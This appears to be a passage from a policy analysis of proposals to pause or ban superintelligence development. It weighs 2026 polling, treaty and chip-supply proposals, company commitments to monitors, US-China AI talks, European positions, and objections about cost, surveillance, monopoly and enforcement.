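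Americans agree even less about who should be in charge. Fox News found voters split between the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent), with 11 per cent for the president. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations were among the top choices. That result is more encouraging for supporters of a worldwide ban, which would need an international body, but it comes from a campaign group.

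When Public First asked the same question in six countries, support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the results. Majorities in several countries would accept falling behind others if that made AI development safer. Trump's voters were less willing. According to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax, almost half of them thought that the United States should not fall behind even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. China, whose consent every serious plan needs, was not among the six countries.

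The people in the Public First poll who wanted a pause agreed that AI is already good enough. That view is close to supporting a training cap or the hardwired pause, since both would let people keep today's models. It is much weaker evidence of support for a plan that would take those models away.

### What companies and campaigners want

In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who drafted the 2023 compute treaty and now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued again for an international ban in the magazine Persuasion. Under the proposal, the United States would ban superintelligence at home, then negotiate an agreement with other countries. Members would respond to violators with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti says the narrow chip supply chain and satellite images make monitoring possible, but expects monitoring to become harder within years.

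Miotti's earlier treaty set a limit in FLOP, but he now defines the ban by the result it forbids, superintelligence. Governments may find this easier to support, since hardly anyone wants machines that could overpower every army. But the agreement would still need a limit on chips or training, because inspectors cannot test a model before it is trained.

Miotti answers those who think a treaty is impossible by saying that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This comparison conflates preventing the spread of nuclear weapons with preventing their use. Several countries have acquired them since 1945 without using them, whereas Miotti's treaty has to stop anyone from building superintelligence at all. His evidence of political support is stronger. Backers of a prohibition include former national security adviser Susan Rice and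 former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, and more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits.

Amodei asks for less in his September essay, which calls for an industry-wide effort to slow down, with independent monitors inside AI companies, common standards among democracies and ways to make Chinese companies comply. Anthropic immediately committed to the monitors, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither company offered to stop development altogether. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei concedes the United States and China may not be able to agree on a limit they can verify.

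Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded. He resigned in November over his personal conduct, and his interim successor, Colette Kress, has indicated that she expects the company to keep growing. Nvidia has more to lose from a supply ban than any AI laboratory, because about 93 per cent of its revenue comes from data centres. Laboratories that already have many chips might gain from a ban, since new competitors could not buy their own.

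### Washington, Beijing and Europe

Trump's refusal has been consistent. In September he called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and argued that American law already bans dangerous technology and punishes the damage it causes. In November he told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He added that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

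A ban has more supporters in Congress. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence before 2027. Republican losses in the November 2026 midterm elections may help. But Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a presidential veto, and it cannot negotiate a treaty itself.

China has asked for safety cooperation without offering to stop developing AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that President Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". In September, Xi had promoted a Chinese-led network for open-source AI in developing countries. The two positions may conflict, because no government can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

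The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, and the Chinese one "AI". In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said each side would use the channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

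Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump announced that they would create joint safety mechanisms but gave no details. None of these commitments limits training or chip production. A warning channel also depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would put foreign inspectors in each country's data centres.

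The competition over chips continued. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. Bessent saw no contradiction, arguing in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If both governments reason this way, they can share safety methods, but neither will accept a limit that might weaken its position.

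Trump also said in November that he would forbid American companies from building data centres abroad, though he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. Such a rule would put more chips where one government could count them, but it would not reduce the number of chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

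European leaders sound more willing. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause in September and invited the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support one. The EU has few frontier developers to lose, and the Dutch and German governments could stop the supply of EUV machines. Doing so against American wishes would be a far bigger step than supporting a pause in a speech, and the EU has spent much of the past year trying to catch up in AI.

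### Objections and replies

Many people object to a ban because better AI might cure diseases or make everyone richer. MIRI replies that its draft treaty would still allow today's models and applied research. This answer works better for a training cap than for a supply ban, since medical researchers need chips too. It is also incomplete, because some discoveries may depend on general models more capable than today's. On Carlsmith's figures, a ten-year pause would have to lower the risk from AI by 1 to 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, if each year of delay does equal harm.

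Others fear that governments would have to monitor private computing. There would be little need for this at first, because MIRI's limit does not cover gaming PCs, but a limit that fell as algorithms improved could cover them within a few years. Restricting research could delay this, but governments would then have to monitor researchers. A production halt raises the least concern about surveillance, since inspectors would work in a few factories and would not monitor users.

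A pause could also protect the companies that already have the best models. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation and shape it to "prevent competition". This suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. The danger could still be real, since a company can profit from a rule that is also needed. Regulators could restrain the monopolists that Eichengreen and colleagues warn of by capping prices or making the firms license their models, and open-weight models would provide some competition. These remedies would have to work for a decade against very rich companies.

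Enforcement could lead to war. Miotti relies on sanctions and export controls, while MIRI's draft also allows air strikes as a last resort. If the United States and China both joined, they could probably pressure most other countries into complying without using force. But neither could safely coerce the other, so a ban between them has to rest on consent. Beijing threatened countermeasures over a rule on rented chips, and would presumably respond much more strongly to a complete embargo or an attack on a data centre. Supporters can answer that an unrestricted race for military advantage also creates a risk of war, but nobody can say which risk is greater.

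Many people doubt that the danger is serious enough to justify any of this. In the six countries that Public First surveyed, between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was very low or non-existent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. On Carlsmith's figures, a ten-year pause that eliminated a total risk of 0.5 per cent would still not be worthwhile. If the risk were 10 per cent, a pause that removed only a tenth of it would just meet the lower threshold, which gives the most weight to future generations. Much of the dispute over costs is therefore about the probability of catastrophe, which neither side can measure.

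Trump's argument that existing law is sufficient has the same weakness as Aguirre's reliance on liability, because no court could act after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### Whether moderate measures are easier to agree on

Governments and companies have so far accepted the least demanding measures. Two laboratories agreed to admit monitors, and Washington and Beijing agreed to exchange warnings. These commitments don't require any of them to give up chips or training runs. Amodei's proposal to slow development without stopping it was also moderate, but Trump rejected it within two days.

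His main reason was China, which is a stronger objection to some moderate measures than to a mutual ban. If the United States paused alone, it would give up new models, and a Chinese company could soon catch up. If both countries stopped, neither would fall behind because of the agreement. A treaty is much harder to negotiate and verify than a national law, but it at least offers something in return to a president who cares mainly about staying ahead.

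The polls do not clearly favour moderate measures over stricter ones. In the Public First poll, the Sanders and Casar bill, which combines a pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, received more support than a simple pause. The two questions were worded differently, however, so the results are hard to compare. CBS News found more support for slowing down than for stopping. Voters might judge a chip ban differently once it raised the price of services they use. In the Fox News survey, 48 per cent of respondents already used AI at least monthly.

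Moderate measures also differ widely in how much protection they provide for their cost. A training cap that both countries enforced would prevent new models but preserve today's services and most chip sales. Halting chip production would eliminate hundreds of billions of dollars a year in sales and still leave enough chips for many more frontier training runs.

Waiting for better political conditions can make a halt to chip production more expensive. A halt in late 2026 would have broken far larger contracts than one in the spring. If Nvidia's purchase commitments keep growing at anything like their recent rate, each year of partial measures that leave chip production alone will add to the cost of a later halt and give more companies a reason to oppose it.
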